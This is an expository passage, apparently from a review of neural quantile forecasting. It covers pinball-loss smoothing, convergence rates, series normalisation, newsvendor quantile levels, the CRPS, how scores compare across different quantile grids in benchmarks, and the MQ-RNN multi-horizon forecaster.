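In *ConquerNet*, Luo, Wu and Wu (2026) tested convolution smoothing on neural networks. They generated data from three known formulas with heavy-tailed noise so they could measure each forecast's squared distance from the true quantile. For each formula, they trained networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers at five quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95. This gave 30 combinations for each sample size, and they averaged 50 runs of each. With 10,000 training examples, the Gaussian kernel was more accurate than the plain pinball loss in 23 of the 30 combinations.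 With 1,000 examples, it was more accurate in only 13, and it was less accurate in all six combinations at level 0.95. The abstract's claim of better accuracy across the board, especially at extreme quantiles, is therefore too strong for small samples.

Smoothing helped most at level 0.95 with the deeper network on the first formula. The plain network's error rose from 0.13 with 5,000 examples to 0.39 with 10,000, while the smoothed network's error was 0.07. More data shouldn't make forecasts worse, so training on the plain loss probably failed in some runs, and smoothing may help mainly by preventing such failures.

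The ordinary gains are harder to interpret. On the second formula, with the shallower network and 10,000 examples, smoothing reduced the error at the median from 0.0145 to 0.0128. In a separate experiment with the same formula, network and sample size, the error without smoothing was 0.0164, so the two unsmoothed results differ by about as much as smoothing improved the first. The first experiment used a bandwidth of 0.001, and the noise had a spread of around 1. With the uniform kernel, fewer than ten of the 10,000 outcomes would therefore be close enough to the true median for smoothing to change their gradients, yet the improvement with that kernel was the same.

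On a real dataset of about 35,000 men, smoothing with a Gaussian kernel lowered the pinball loss of body mass index predictions at level 0.75 by only 0.1%, from 2.0534 to 2.0513, but training took about 80% as long as without smoothing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing can't fully compensate for a low density of outcomes around the quantile, which is the usual difficulty at extreme levels.

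### Error rates for ReLU networks

White's result says that the error eventually vanishes, without saying how fast. Madrid Padilla and colleagues proved rates for deep networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output the larger of their input and zero. Their most general bound on the mean squared error has two parts. One is the approximation error, which reflects how close the best network of the chosen size comes to the true quantile function. The other grows with the size of the network and shrinks with the number of examples n, roughly as

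√(L W log U log n / n)

where L is the number of layers, W the number of weights and U the number of units. A bigger network lowers the first part and raises the second.

For a quantile function with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and d inputs, they showed that a suitably sized network has a mean squared error of order

n^(−2s / (2s + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can do better for every function of that smoothness. With s = 2 and two inputs, the error falls as n^(−2/3), and halving it takes 2.8 times as much data. With ten inputs it falls as n^(−2/7), and halving it takes 11 times as much.

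Madrid Padilla and colleagues also considered quantile functions composed of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. Networks can avoid the penalty for many inputs in this case, because the convergence rate depends on the number of inputs to each simpler function, not on the total. For example, a function of ten inputs composed of smooth functions of two inputs each can be as easy to learn as a function of two inputs.

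Earlier results of this kind for squared-error networks assumed normally distributed noise. The pinball results allow heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance. But they require a density that stays above some positive number near the quantile, and the constant in the bound grows as that number shrinks. Luo and colleagues proved nearly the same rate for smoothed networks, provided h² is at most of order n^(−s / (2s + d)).

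These theorems may not apply to neural forecasters in practice. Most of them assume independent examples, and consecutive days of sales are not independent, though White's result and some later ones for single-layer networks do cover time series. The theorems also assume that most of the network's weights are zero and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, but gradient descent guarantees neither.

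Madrid Padilla and colleagues also ran simulations with networks of two hidden layers, each with 200 units. In one simulation with infinite-variance noise and 10,000 examples, the pinball network's mean squared error at the median was 0.01, against 0.94 for a network trained on squared error. The noise was symmetric, so both networks were estimating the same quantity. With only 100 examples, the squared-error network did better in two of the three settings with two inputs, and in one of them its error was 0.28, against 2.21 for the pinball network. Splines, which join smooth polynomial pieces, beat the pinball network on the smoothest of the three functions. The pinball network's errors were larger in the tails than at the median. With infinite-variance noise and 1,000 examples, its error was 0.04 at the median and 0.36 at level 0.05.

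### Large series and small series

A forecaster often trains one network on many time series, such as the sales of every product in a shop. The pinball loss is in the same units as the outcome, so its size depends on the scale of the series. If one product sells 10,000 units a day, another sells 10, and both forecasts are 10% too low, the first product's loss is 1,000 times the second's. A network trained to minimise the total loss will lose accuracy on hundreds of small products if that slightly improves the forecast for one large one.

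The gradient of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast is −q or 1 − q for both products, but the chain rule multiplies it by the derivative of the forecast with respect to each weight, which depends on scale. If the forecast is a weight multiplied by last week's sales, that derivative is last week's sales, which is 10,000 for one product and 10 for the other, so the large product moves the weight 1,000 times as far.

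The usual remedy is to normalise each series by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, both calculated from its history. The network predicts normalised quantiles from normalised inputs, and the forecaster multiplies the predictions by σ and adds μ to return to the original units. Dividing the outcome and the forecast by σ also divides the pinball loss by σ, so training on normalised values is equivalent to weighting each series by 1/σ. This weighting changes how the network trades off errors on different series, but not which quantile is best for each. It can also create a mismatch between training and evaluation if the forecaster then scores the model with the weighted quantile loss, which gives large series more weight.

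Normalising does not remove extreme values within a series, such as a day with 50 times the normal sales. Many recent models therefore also apply the inverse hyperbolic sine,

asinh(z) = ln(z + √(z² + 1))

This function is close to z for small values and grows like a logarithm for large ones. It turns 0.1 into 0.0998, 10 into 3.0 and 100 into 5.3. Unlike the logarithm, it accepts zero and negative numbers. It also preserves order, so its inverse, the hyperbolic sine (sinh), converts the predicted quantiles back. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, recover their forecasts as

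ŷ = sinh(output) × σ + μ

For demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, an output of 1.067 at level 0.9 gives sinh(1.067) = 1.28, so the P90 is 500 + 20 × 1.28 = 525.6.

The mean and standard deviation must come from data available at the forecast origin. That is easy for a single forecast, but modern networks often make many forecasts from each stretch of a series. They divide the stretch into patches, or blocks of consecutive observations, and learn to predict each patch from the ones before it in a single pass. If μ and σ come from the whole stretch, they contain information about later patches. For example, if a series stays near 100 for the first half and near 200 for the second, its overall mean is about 150. The normalised values in the first half are then all negative, which indicates that the series will rise. The model won't have this information when it makes real forecasts.

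*Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* compares three ways of calculating μ and σ, each with and without the inverse hyperbolic sine. The first uses the whole stretch, the second only the first eight patches, and the third all the patches up to the one before the forecast. For each of the six versions, the study trained a network with 300 million weights on the pinball loss and tested it on about 115,000 series.

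Whole-stretch normalisation reached the lowest training loss but did not give the best forecasts. The leaked information probably explains much of the low loss. The third method with the inverse hyperbolic sine forecast best when the model had 256 or 512 past observations, and the first-eight-patches method without that transform forecast best when it had 128. A pinball loss calculated on normalised values depends on the σ used, so it is a poor way to choose between normalisation methods. It is better to compare them on held-out data in the original units.

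The inverse hyperbolic sine improved the third method and made the first-eight-patches method worse. One plausible reason is that a series can drift far from its first eight patches, which produces large normalised values. Converting these back from the transformed scale magnifies errors. An output of 3.0 converts to 10.0 and an output of 3.1 converts to 11.1, so a miss of 0.1 becomes an 11% error. Without the transform, a miss of 0.1 on a normalised value of 10 is a 1% error.

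## 2007 to 2020: which quantile levels to forecast

The choice of quantile levels determines which parts of each series' distribution the network learns to forecast. A network trained at levels 0.5 and 0.9 doesn't forecast P10 or P99, so its user can't tell how low demand might fall or how high it might rise on the most extreme days. Forecasters sometimes choose levels to suit the decision that depends on the forecast, but more often they have taken them from an earlier paper or a competition.

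### The stocking problem

A shop has to order its stock for a day before it knows the demand. Each unit of demand that it can't meet costs it an amount a, in lost profit and perhaps in lost customers. Each unsold unit costs it an amount b. If the shop stocks ŷ units and customers want y, the cost is

a (y − ŷ) when y ≥ ŷ

b (ŷ − y) when y < ŷ

Dividing both lines by a + b gives the pinball loss at level

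q = a / (a + b)

so the stock with the lowest expected cost is the q-quantile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller whose newspapers lose their value overnight.

If a missing unit costs 9 and an unsold one costs 1, the level is 0.9, and the shop's cost is ten times the pinball loss. At the P90, one more unit has a 10% chance of selling, which would save 9, and a 90% chance of being left over, which would cost 1. The expected saving and the expected cost are both 0.9, so the shop gains nothing by changing its order. For normally distributed demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, the expected costs are:

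| Stock | Quantile level | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500.0 | 0.5 | 79.8 |
| 516.8 | 0.8 | 39.2 |
| 525.6 | 0.9 | 35.1 |
| 532.9 | 0.95 | 37.1 |
| 546.5 | 0.99 | 47.2 |

Stocking the median costs more than twice as much as stocking the P90. But the cost changes slowly near its minimum, and the P95 is only 6% more expensive than the P90, so the shop doesn't need to know a and b exactly.

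Garza Ramírez (2021), in *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management*, derives the level from prices. The shop buys a unit for v and sells it for p. It recovers g from each unsold unit and pays an extra penalty B for each unit of unmet demand. A missing unit then costs p − v + B and an unsold one costs v − g, so the best level is

q = (p − v + B) / (p − g + B)

With a price of 10, a purchase cost of 6, a recovery value of 5 and a penalty of 5, the quantile level is 9/10. For a sandwich that costs 3, sells for 5 and is thrown away if unsold, the level is 2/5 if the shop ignores the penalty, so the owner should expect to sell out on most days.

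The formula covers a single period. If the shop can sell leftover units the next day, an unsold unit costs only its storage, so the quantile level rises. The penalty B is hard to measure because few shops know how many customers they lose when a shelf is empty, so many retailers choose a service level directly. Online grocers often aim for 97% to 99%. If that means the chance of meeting all demand in a period, the target implies that a missing unit costs 32 to 99 times as much as an unsold one.

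Different products therefore need different levels, and a model with a few fixed outputs can't match them all. Garza Ramírez assumes that the best level is already known, and trains a network on 10,000 products of the Mexican retailer El Globo at levels 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The part of the business that owned the data asked for those four levels. *Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*, by Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues, describes Amazon's approach, which forecasts fixed levels and calculates any other level that a user requests. It interpolates linearly between the fixed levels and assumes exponential tails beyond the outermost ones. In the demand example, linear interpolation between the P50 and the P90 gives a P70 of 512.8, compared with a true value of 510.5.

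### Losses that lead to a quantile

The stocking cost grows in proportion to the number of units missing or left over, but many real costs don't. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) reviews which losses still make a quantile the best forecast. Such losses are called consistent. A loss is consistent for the q-quantile if, whatever the distribution of the outcome, no forecast has a smaller expected loss than the q-quantile.

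The pinball loss is consistent, and so is every loss of the form

L = q (g(y) − g(ŷ)) when y ≥ ŷ

L = (1 − q)(g(ŷ) − g(y)) when y < ŷ

where g is a function that never decreases. Gneiting calls these losses generalised piecewise linear. They are pinball losses on a transformed scale, and they work because quantiles survive any transformation that preserves order. The converse is also true, apart from some technical conditions. If a loss always has the q-quantile as its best forecast, it has this form for some g.

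In wind power, for example, the energy in the wind grows with the cube of its speed until the turbines reach their limit. A farm that forecasts too little wind sells its surplus energy at a loss, and one that forecasts too much has to buy the shortfall on the spot market. In the slides *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, Gneiting takes g to be the cube of the wind speed, capped at 20 metres per second. The best forecast of wind speed is still a quantile, and its level still depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

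The choice of g does matter when forecasts are imperfect, because it changes how heavily each error is penalised. Suppose two products sell 10 and 1,000 units. One forecaster predicts medians of 20 and 1,000, and another predicts 10 and 1,050. The ordinary pinball loss at level 0.5 adds up to 5 for the first forecaster and 25 for the second. If g is the logarithm, the sums are 0.35 and 0.02, so the second forecaster has the lower loss. Both losses are consistent for the median, but they give different weight to a miss on a small product, much as different ways of normalising a series do.

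A loss that is not consistent for the quantity being forecast can rank a poor forecast above an informed one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value is the square of a normal variable. A statistician who knows each day's true distribution forecasts its mean, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician's mean absolute error is 0.97 and the pessimist's is 0.96. Absolute error is consistent for the median, which for this asset is less than half the mean. Forecasting each day's true median instead lowers the error to 0.86.

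Some quantities have no consistent loss, meaning that no loss makes them the best single forecast. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the tail beyond a quantile. For the demand example at level 0.9, it is 535.1, so on days when demand exceeds the P90, it does so by 9.5 units on average. You can't get this number from a P90 forecast alone. But it equals the average of all the quantiles above level 0.9, so a model that forecasts many of them can approximate it. The midpoint of two quantiles, such as the P10 and the P90, generally has no consistent loss either, so a forecaster who wants it has to forecast both quantiles.

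### P50 and P90 as a habit

Many neural forecasting papers report scores at exactly two quantile levels, 0.5 and 0.9. An early source of this habit is research at Amazon. *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories* (Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert, 2016) presented a method for products with long runs of zero sales and occasional bursts. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2017) extended that work. The 2017 paper's largest dataset covers about 535,000 products, which sold nothing on 83% of days.

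The extended paper scores the total demand over a span of days, such as the first eight weeks after the forecast origin. That suits ordering, because one order usually has to last until the next delivery. The model draws 100 sample paths and takes the quantile of their totals over the span. The loss is

2 (y − ŷ)(q − 1[y ≤ ŷ])

which is twice the pinball loss. Seeger and colleagues average this loss over products and call the results P50 risk and P90 risk. They justify the levels only in passing: P50 risk is the mean absolute error, and the 0.9 quantile is "often relevant for automated ordering". They don't give the costs that would lead to 0.9.

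Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, compared their recurrent network with this method and kept its two levels. They give no reason for them beyond following the earlier work. They did change the metric by dividing the summed loss by the summed outcomes:

q-risk = 2 × (sum of pinball losses) / (sum of |y|)

Later work added the absolute value, which sales data doesn't need because sales are never negative. Many later papers call this quantity the weighted quantile loss (WQL) and often average it over several levels. At level 0.5, it equals the summed absolute error of the median forecast divided by the summed outcomes. *DeepAR* calls that the normalised deviation, and other papers call it the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE).

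The formula printed in *DeepAR* swaps the two weights. Taken literally, at q = 0.9 it would penalize a forecast that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the P10 would score best. The Seeger paper gives the correct formula.

Dividing by the summed outcomes makes the q-risk independent of the unit of measurement, but large series still dominate it. Suppose one product sells 1,000 items with a P90 forecast of 1,200, and another sells 10 with a P90 forecast of 8. Their pinball losses are 20 and 1.8, so the combined q-risk is 2 × 21.8 / 1,010 = 0.043. Calculated separately, the q-risk is 0.04 for the large product and 0.36 for the small one. The ratio is also unstable when outcomes are close to zero or can be positive or negative, as with temperatures in Celsius.

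Scoring the P90 as well as the median can change which method looks better. *DeepAR* reports results for a simplified network that neither rescales its inputs nor samples high-selling products more often in training. On total sales over the first eight weeks for about 535,000 products, this network's P50 risk was 29% lower than that of the 2016 method, but its P90 risk was 12% higher. A shop that ordered by the P90 would have been better off with the older method. The full DeepAR model had a lower risk than the 2016 method at both levels, by 32% and 12%. For the twelve weeks that began three weeks after the forecast origin, its advantage shrank to 1% and 0%.

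But P50 and P90 leave the lower half of the distribution unscored. A model could predict a P10 of minus 1,000 for every product and its P50 and P90 risks would not change. *DeepAR* shows 80% intervals in its charts, which need a P10, but its accuracy tables do not score it. Salinas and colleagues partly fill the gap by plotting coverage at every percentile for one dataset of about 40,000 products. The omission matters little for slow sellers over short spans, because their P10 is usually zero. It matters more for a bakery that throws away unsold bread, or for a power company that has to know how little wind there might be.

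Using only levels 0.5 and 0.9 has worse consequences for a network trained on the pinball loss than for DeepAR, because the network then forecasts no quantiles below the median. DeepAR learns a whole distribution by maximising the likelihood, so its lower tail is trained even if nobody scores it.

### Ninety-nine levels, and nine

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014), which Tao Hong and colleagues organised, had separate tracks for electricity demand, electricity prices, wind power and solar power. In every track, competitors had to submit 99 quantiles for each hour, at levels 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, or 71,280 numbers for a 30-day month. The score was the pinball loss averaged over all levels and hours.

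The grid isn't tied to any one decision. Users of a demand forecast have different costs, and with 99 levels almost any of them can find a suitable quantile. Pierre Gaillard, Yannig Goude and Raphaël Nedellec won the demand and price tracks, using methods that included fitting smooth curves for effects such as temperature and feeding those curves into a linear quantile regression. The dataset remained in use as a benchmark, including for the neural network MQ-RNN in 2017.

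The M5 competition of 2020, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues organised, used fewer levels but reached further into the tails. Its uncertainty track asked for sales forecasts for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, together with totals by category, store and state. That made 42,840 series, each with a horizon of 28 days. The nine levels came from four prediction intervals and the median:

| Interval | Lower level | Upper level |
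|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The competition left out the P90, so it did not directly test the forecast that the stocking example needs. The extreme levels are also hard to evaluate. A correct forecast at level 0.995 is too low on one day in 200, so a typical series would have no such day in its 28. Across all 42,840 series there should be about 6,000 such days, but many of them come from the same events, because a busy day in one store also raises the totals for its state.

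To put products with different sales volumes on one scale, the organisers divided each series' average pinball loss by its average absolute day-to-day change in past sales. If a product sold 0, 2, 1, 4 and 1 units on five days, the changes are 2, 1, 3 and 3, and their average is 2.25. If the forecast at level 0.975 is then 5 and the product sells 7, the pinball loss is 1.95 and the scaled loss is 1.95 / 2.25, or about 0.87. The formula does not multiply the loss by 2. The final score averaged the scaled losses over the nine levels and weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars.

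The scaling makes a score interpretable for a single product, unlike the q-risk, whose denominator pools all products. But a product whose past sales barely changed has a tiny denominator, so a sudden change in demand produces a very large score.

David Lander and Russ Wolfinger won with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They scored more than a fifth better than the best statistical benchmark. Most of the other leading teams also used boosted trees. The result shows that neural networks were not the obvious choice for forecasting retail quantiles in 2020. It is not evidence against the pinball loss, which trees can minimise just as networks can.

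### The CRPS and the pinball loss

As a grid becomes finer, the average loss over its levels approaches a score for the whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Its usual definition compares the predicted distribution function F with a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

This formula contains no quantiles, but it equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. At level q, each unit of distance between the predicted quantile and the outcome adds q to the loss if the prediction is too low and 1 − q if it is too high. We can therefore add up the loss point by point along the number line instead of level by level.

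Take a point x below the outcome. It lies in the gap for every level whose quantile is below x, which means the levels from 0 to F(x). Each of these contributes its own q, so the total at x is

∫ q dq from 0 to F(x) = F(x)² / 2

Now take a point x above the outcome. It lies in the gap for every level whose quantile is above x, which means the levels from F(x) to 1. Each contributes 1 − q, and the total is

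∫ (1 − q) dq from F(x) to 1 = (1 − F(x))² / 2

These are half of the squared differences in the definition of the CRPS, below and above the outcome. Adding them up along the line gives half the CRPS, so

CRPS = 2 ∫ L dq, with q from 0 to 1

where L is the pinball loss at level q. This is also why a factor of 2 in the pinball loss is convenient. With it, the average loss over all levels is the CRPS itself.

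If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single value ŷ, every quantile equals ŷ. The quantile loss at level q is then |y − ŷ| multiplied by q if y is above ŷ, or by 1 − q if it is below. Both weights average one half over all levels, and the CRPS is twice the average quantile loss, so it equals the absolute error |y − ŷ|. We can therefore use the CRPS to compare a point forecast fairly with a full distribution, and it has the same units as the outcome.

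The CRPS is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if no other distribution does as well. The 2007 journal version, which became a standard reference, treats higher scores as better, but most recent papers treat lower scores as better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Quantile loss averaged over a fixed grid of levels is proper but not strictly so, because two distributions with the same quantiles at those levels get the same score even if they differ elsewhere.

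For a standard normal outcome and a perfect forecast, all of this can be calculated. Let z be the true q-quantile and φ the normal density. The pinball loss is (y − z)(q − 1[y < z]), and its expected value is

−qz − E[(y − z) 1[y < z]]

For a standard normal variable, the average of y × 1[y < z] is −φ(z), and the average of 1[y < z] is q. The expression becomes −qz + φ(z) + qz = φ(z). The smallest possible expected loss at a level is therefore the density at that level's quantile, which is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at level 0.9 and 0.027 at level 0.99.

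Integrating φ(z) over all quantile levels is the same as integrating φ(z)² over z, which gives 1/(2√π) = 0.282. The expected CRPS of the perfect forecast is twice that, 1/√π = 0.564, which is 29% lower than the 0.798 expected from forecasting only the median.

Even a perfect forecast has a positive score, and most of it comes from the middle levels. Levels below 0.05 and above 0.95 make up a tenth of the range but contribute only 2% of the CRPS. Large errors in the tails can therefore barely change the score. Suppose a forecaster gets 98 percentiles right but issues the P97 in place of the P99, so outcomes exceed it three times as often as they should. The pinball loss at level 0.99 rises by 14%, but the average over the 99 levels of GEFCom2014 rises by about 0.01%.

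Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, weight the quantile levels before integrating the loss over them. The weights can emphasise the tails. For example, (2q − 1)² is 0 at the median, 0.64 at levels 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.96 at level 0.99. The weighted score is still proper as long as the forecaster sets the weights in advance. Other researchers' earlier weighted comparison, based on likelihoods, is not proper, so a forecaster can do better on it by issuing a distribution they don't believe. Scoring on a fixed grid is an extreme case of weighting, in which a few levels get all the weight. P50 and P90 risk together put half the weight on the median and half on level 0.9.

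### Why scores on different grids don't compare

The same perfect forecast gets a different score on each grid of quantile levels. In this table, the outcome is standard normal and the score is twice the pinball loss, averaged over the grid's levels.

| Levels | Score of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.798 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.574 |
| 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.500 |
| Nine deciles, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.617 |
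| The nine levels of M5 | 0.373 |
| 99 percentiles | 0.570 |
| All levels (CRPS) | 0.564 |

The M5 levels give a score 40% lower than the nine deciles do, because four of the M5 levels are far out in the tails, where the loss is small. Many recent neural forecasters use the nine deciles, and papers often describe the average loss over them as an approximation of the CRPS. For the perfect normal forecast, this average is 9% higher than the CRPS, mostly because the nine levels leave out both ends of the range, where the loss falls to zero. Dividing the sum of the nine losses by 10 instead of 9 gives 0.556, which is within 2% of the CRPS.

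None of this affects a comparison between two models on the same data and the same grid, but it matters when a table mixes grids, as happens in *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tests whether forecasters can predict how a system will respond to planned changes, such as higher or lower demand on a data centre. Its 37,665 tasks come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The main metric is the WQL, which the benchmark converts to a skill score. This score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a baseline that repeats the last observed value.

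The pretrained forecasting models in the test output the nine deciles. Ashok and colleagues also tested large language models, which read the series as text. When they prompted these models for many quantiles, the answers became too long and the formatting failed, so they requested only the median and scored it at level 0.5.

| Model | Skill on WQL | Skill on WAPE (median only) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.5% | 72.5% |
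| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| t0-gamma | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The language models and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, have the same skill on both metrics because they give only point forecasts. Repeating the point forecast at all nine deciles would not have changed their scores, because the decile levels average 0.5, which makes twice the average pinball loss equal to the absolute error. The pretrained forecasting models do better on the WQL than on the WAPE because their eight quantiles other than the median carry information about uncertainty. For t0-gamma, the error relative to the baseline is 41.6% on the WAPE and 35.5% on the WQL, about 15% lower.

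Claude's lead over t0-gamma is therefore 14 percentage points on the median and 8 on the WQL. The WQL lead depends both on how accurate each model's median is and on whether the model gave any other quantiles. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the median alone puts the language models at a disadvantage. If a good set of quantiles lowered Claude's error by the same 15%, its skill would be about 77%, but nobody knows whether its quantiles would be that good. The WAPE column compares the models like for like, but only on the median. The benchmark has no score for the language models on the P90, the quantile a shop would order by.

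## 2017 to 2019: one loss over many forecast steps

A forecast of the next 28 days at three quantile levels consists of 84 numbers, and training needs one loss for all of them. Most early neural forecasters avoided this problem by learning to predict only the next step. To forecast further ahead, they used each prediction as if it were the observed value and predicted the following step from it. MQ-RNN, which a team at Amazon published in 2017, instead outputs every step and quantile level at once, and its training loss is the sum of their pinball losses.

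### Feeding forecasts back in

Small errors grow when a model uses its own forecasts as inputs. Suppose a model forecasts each day as a multiple of the day before, and its multiple is 1% too high. Its forecast is 1% too high at step 1 and about 32% too high at step 28. Training also doesn't prepare the model for this, because its inputs in training are real outcomes rather than its own forecasts.

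Feeding a predicted quantile back into the model can also make later quantiles wrong, even if the one-step forecasts are perfect. For example, a series might start at 100 and change each day by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The P90 for the first day is 112.8. If the model uses that number as the first day's outcome, its P90 for the second day is another 12.8 higher, at 125.6. The true P90 is 118.1, because a large rise on one day often comes with a smaller rise or a fall on the other. By day 28 the recursive forecast is 459, while the true P90 is 168.

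DeepAR avoids this by drawing a random value from its predicted distribution, using it as input for the next step, and repeating the process to produce many sample paths. But 100 sample paths of 28 days take 2,800 one-step forecasts, and errors can still build up along each path.

*A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that predicts each future step directly from the history up to the forecast origin, without feeding earlier forecasts back in as inputs. Forecasters had done this before with a separate model for each step, which takes a lot of computation and prevents the models from sharing what they learn from the data. A single network with an output for every step shares most of its weights across steps. However, its horizon is fixed, so a network with 28 outputs can't forecast day 29 without feeding forecasts back in.

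### The output matrix and the summed loss

For each origin, MQ-RNN outputs a matrix with a row for each forecast step and a column for each quantile level.

A recurrent network called an LSTM compresses the history into a vector, its state. A small feed-forward network combines this state with known information about the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, to produce one summary for each future step and one shared by all steps. A second small network, with the same weights for every step, turns each step's own summary and the shared summary into that step's quantiles. This gives the forecast sharp spikes at promotions instead of a smooth curve through them.

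The loss is the pinball loss added up over origins t, levels q and steps h:

total loss = Σ over t, q and h of L(y at time t + h, ŷ at level q for step h from origin t)

Here is the sum for one origin with three steps and three levels.

| Step | Outcome | P10, P50, P90 | Loss at P10 | Loss at P50 | Loss at P90 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 90, 100, 110 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
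| 2 | 92 | 86, 100, 116 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 130 | 82, 100, 122 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 27.0 |

The total is 38. The third day accounts for most of it because the outcome was far above the median and also above the P90. Wen and colleagues note that each term can have its own weight, so a forecaster can emphasise some levels or steps.

### Training on every origin

A series of 200 weeks has almost 200 possible forecast origins. The usual method is to cut the series at a random week, train on the forecast from there, and choose another week the next time. The network has to process the history again for every cut. Processing the full history up to each of 200 origins takes 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 weekly updates.

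A recurrent network doesn't need to reprocess the series for each forecast origin. Its state after week 100 depends only on weeks 1 to 100, so a forecast from that state uses no later data. Wen and colleagues applied forecasting layers with shared weights to the state at every week, so a single pass of 200 state updates gives the forecasts from all the origins. They call this forking-sequences. It also works with convolutional networks, as long as the output at each position depends only on inputs up to that position.

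Forecasts made near the end of the training data have some outcomes that fall after the data ends. Suppose a series has 104 weeks and the horizon is 52. Only the first 52 origins have all their outcomes, which gives 52 × 52 = 2,704 pairs of forecast and outcome at each quantile level. MQ-RNN also trains on the later origins and masks the missing targets, leaving their terms out of the sum. Origin 53 adds 51 pairs, origin 54 adds 50, and so on, for 1,326 more pairs at each level. Masking also gives the steps unequal numbers of outcomes, from 103 at step 1 down to 52 at step 52.

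Masking can also exclude other targets from the loss, such as a week when the product was out of stock. The loss should then be averaged over only the remaining terms, because dividing by the total number of positions gives less weight to series with many masked targets.

In *Forking-Sequences*, Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025) later studied why the scheme helps and proved that averaging over T origins in training reduces the variance of the gradient in proportion to 1/T, provided that origins more than M steps apart have independent gradients. With a horizon of 52 weeks, origins less than 52 weeks apart share some of their outcomes, so M is at least 51. The general bound on the variance of such an average is (2M + 1)/T times the variance from a single origin. With M = 51 and 200 origins, that factor is 103/200, so the bound guarantees only about the same reduction as averaging two independent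 origins, although the actual reduction may be much larger.

They also trained the same forecaster with and without forking on 16 datasets from forecasting competitions, using five kinds of network to read the history. Forking lowered the median CRPS, scaled by the size of the outcomes, by 49% for LSTMs, 29% for convolutional networks, 25% for transformers and 6% for state-space models. The largest gains were partly due to poor scores without forking. On the monthly series of the M4 competition, forking cut the LSTM's score from 0.304 to 0.110, which was still worse than exponential smoothing's 0.097. It cut the convolutional network's score from 0.129 to 0.088, which was better than exponential smoothing.

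Forking did not reliably make forecasts steadier from one origin to the next. The forecasts of week 60 made in weeks 50 and 51 enter the sum as separate terms, and the loss does not penalize differences between them. Potosnak and colleagues measured how far each revision moved the forecast away from the eventual outcome. Forking reduced this excess movement by 35% for convolutional networks but increased it by 12% for transformers and 75% for LSTMs. Smoothing successive forecasts of the same date then reduced it by 10% to 13% in every kind of network, with almost no effect on accuracy.

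### Amazon's products and the energy competition

Wen and colleagues tested MQ-RNN on weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained it on data from before 2016 and forecast P10, P50 and P90 from each of the 52 weeks of 2016, up to 52 weeks ahead. They compared it with three variants:

- a network that replaced the pinball loss with a likelihood, assuming that log(y + 1) is normally distributed
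- a network with the pinball loss that trained on random cuts instead of forking
- a network that used the log-normal likelihood and random cuts, and fed its own mean forecasts back in

MQ-RNN was the most accurate at every horizon. The first variant's 80% interval was almost twice as wide as MQ-RNN's on average, and its forecasts were slightly too high. Wen and colleagues suspect that the log-normal shape didn't suit the tails of the data. The comparison with this variant is the most direct test of the loss, because little else differed between the two models.

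The effect of recursion is less clear. The network that fed its forecasts back in as inputs did worse than MQ-RNN, but it also had a different loss and training scheme, so one can't tell how much of the gap came from the feedback. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, it had no particular disadvantage at long horizons, though its forecasts were usually flat.

Wen and colleagues then ran MQ-RNN on two tracks of GEFCom2014, the energy competition that scored 99 percentiles. For electricity prices over the next 24 hours, its average pinball loss was 2.63, against 2.72 for the winner. For electricity demand over the next month, it was 7.43, against 7.45. Both scores would have won, but the competition was over and its outcomes were public. The 0.3% margin on demand is too small to mean much. They did little tuning, choosing their settings from the first few they tried.

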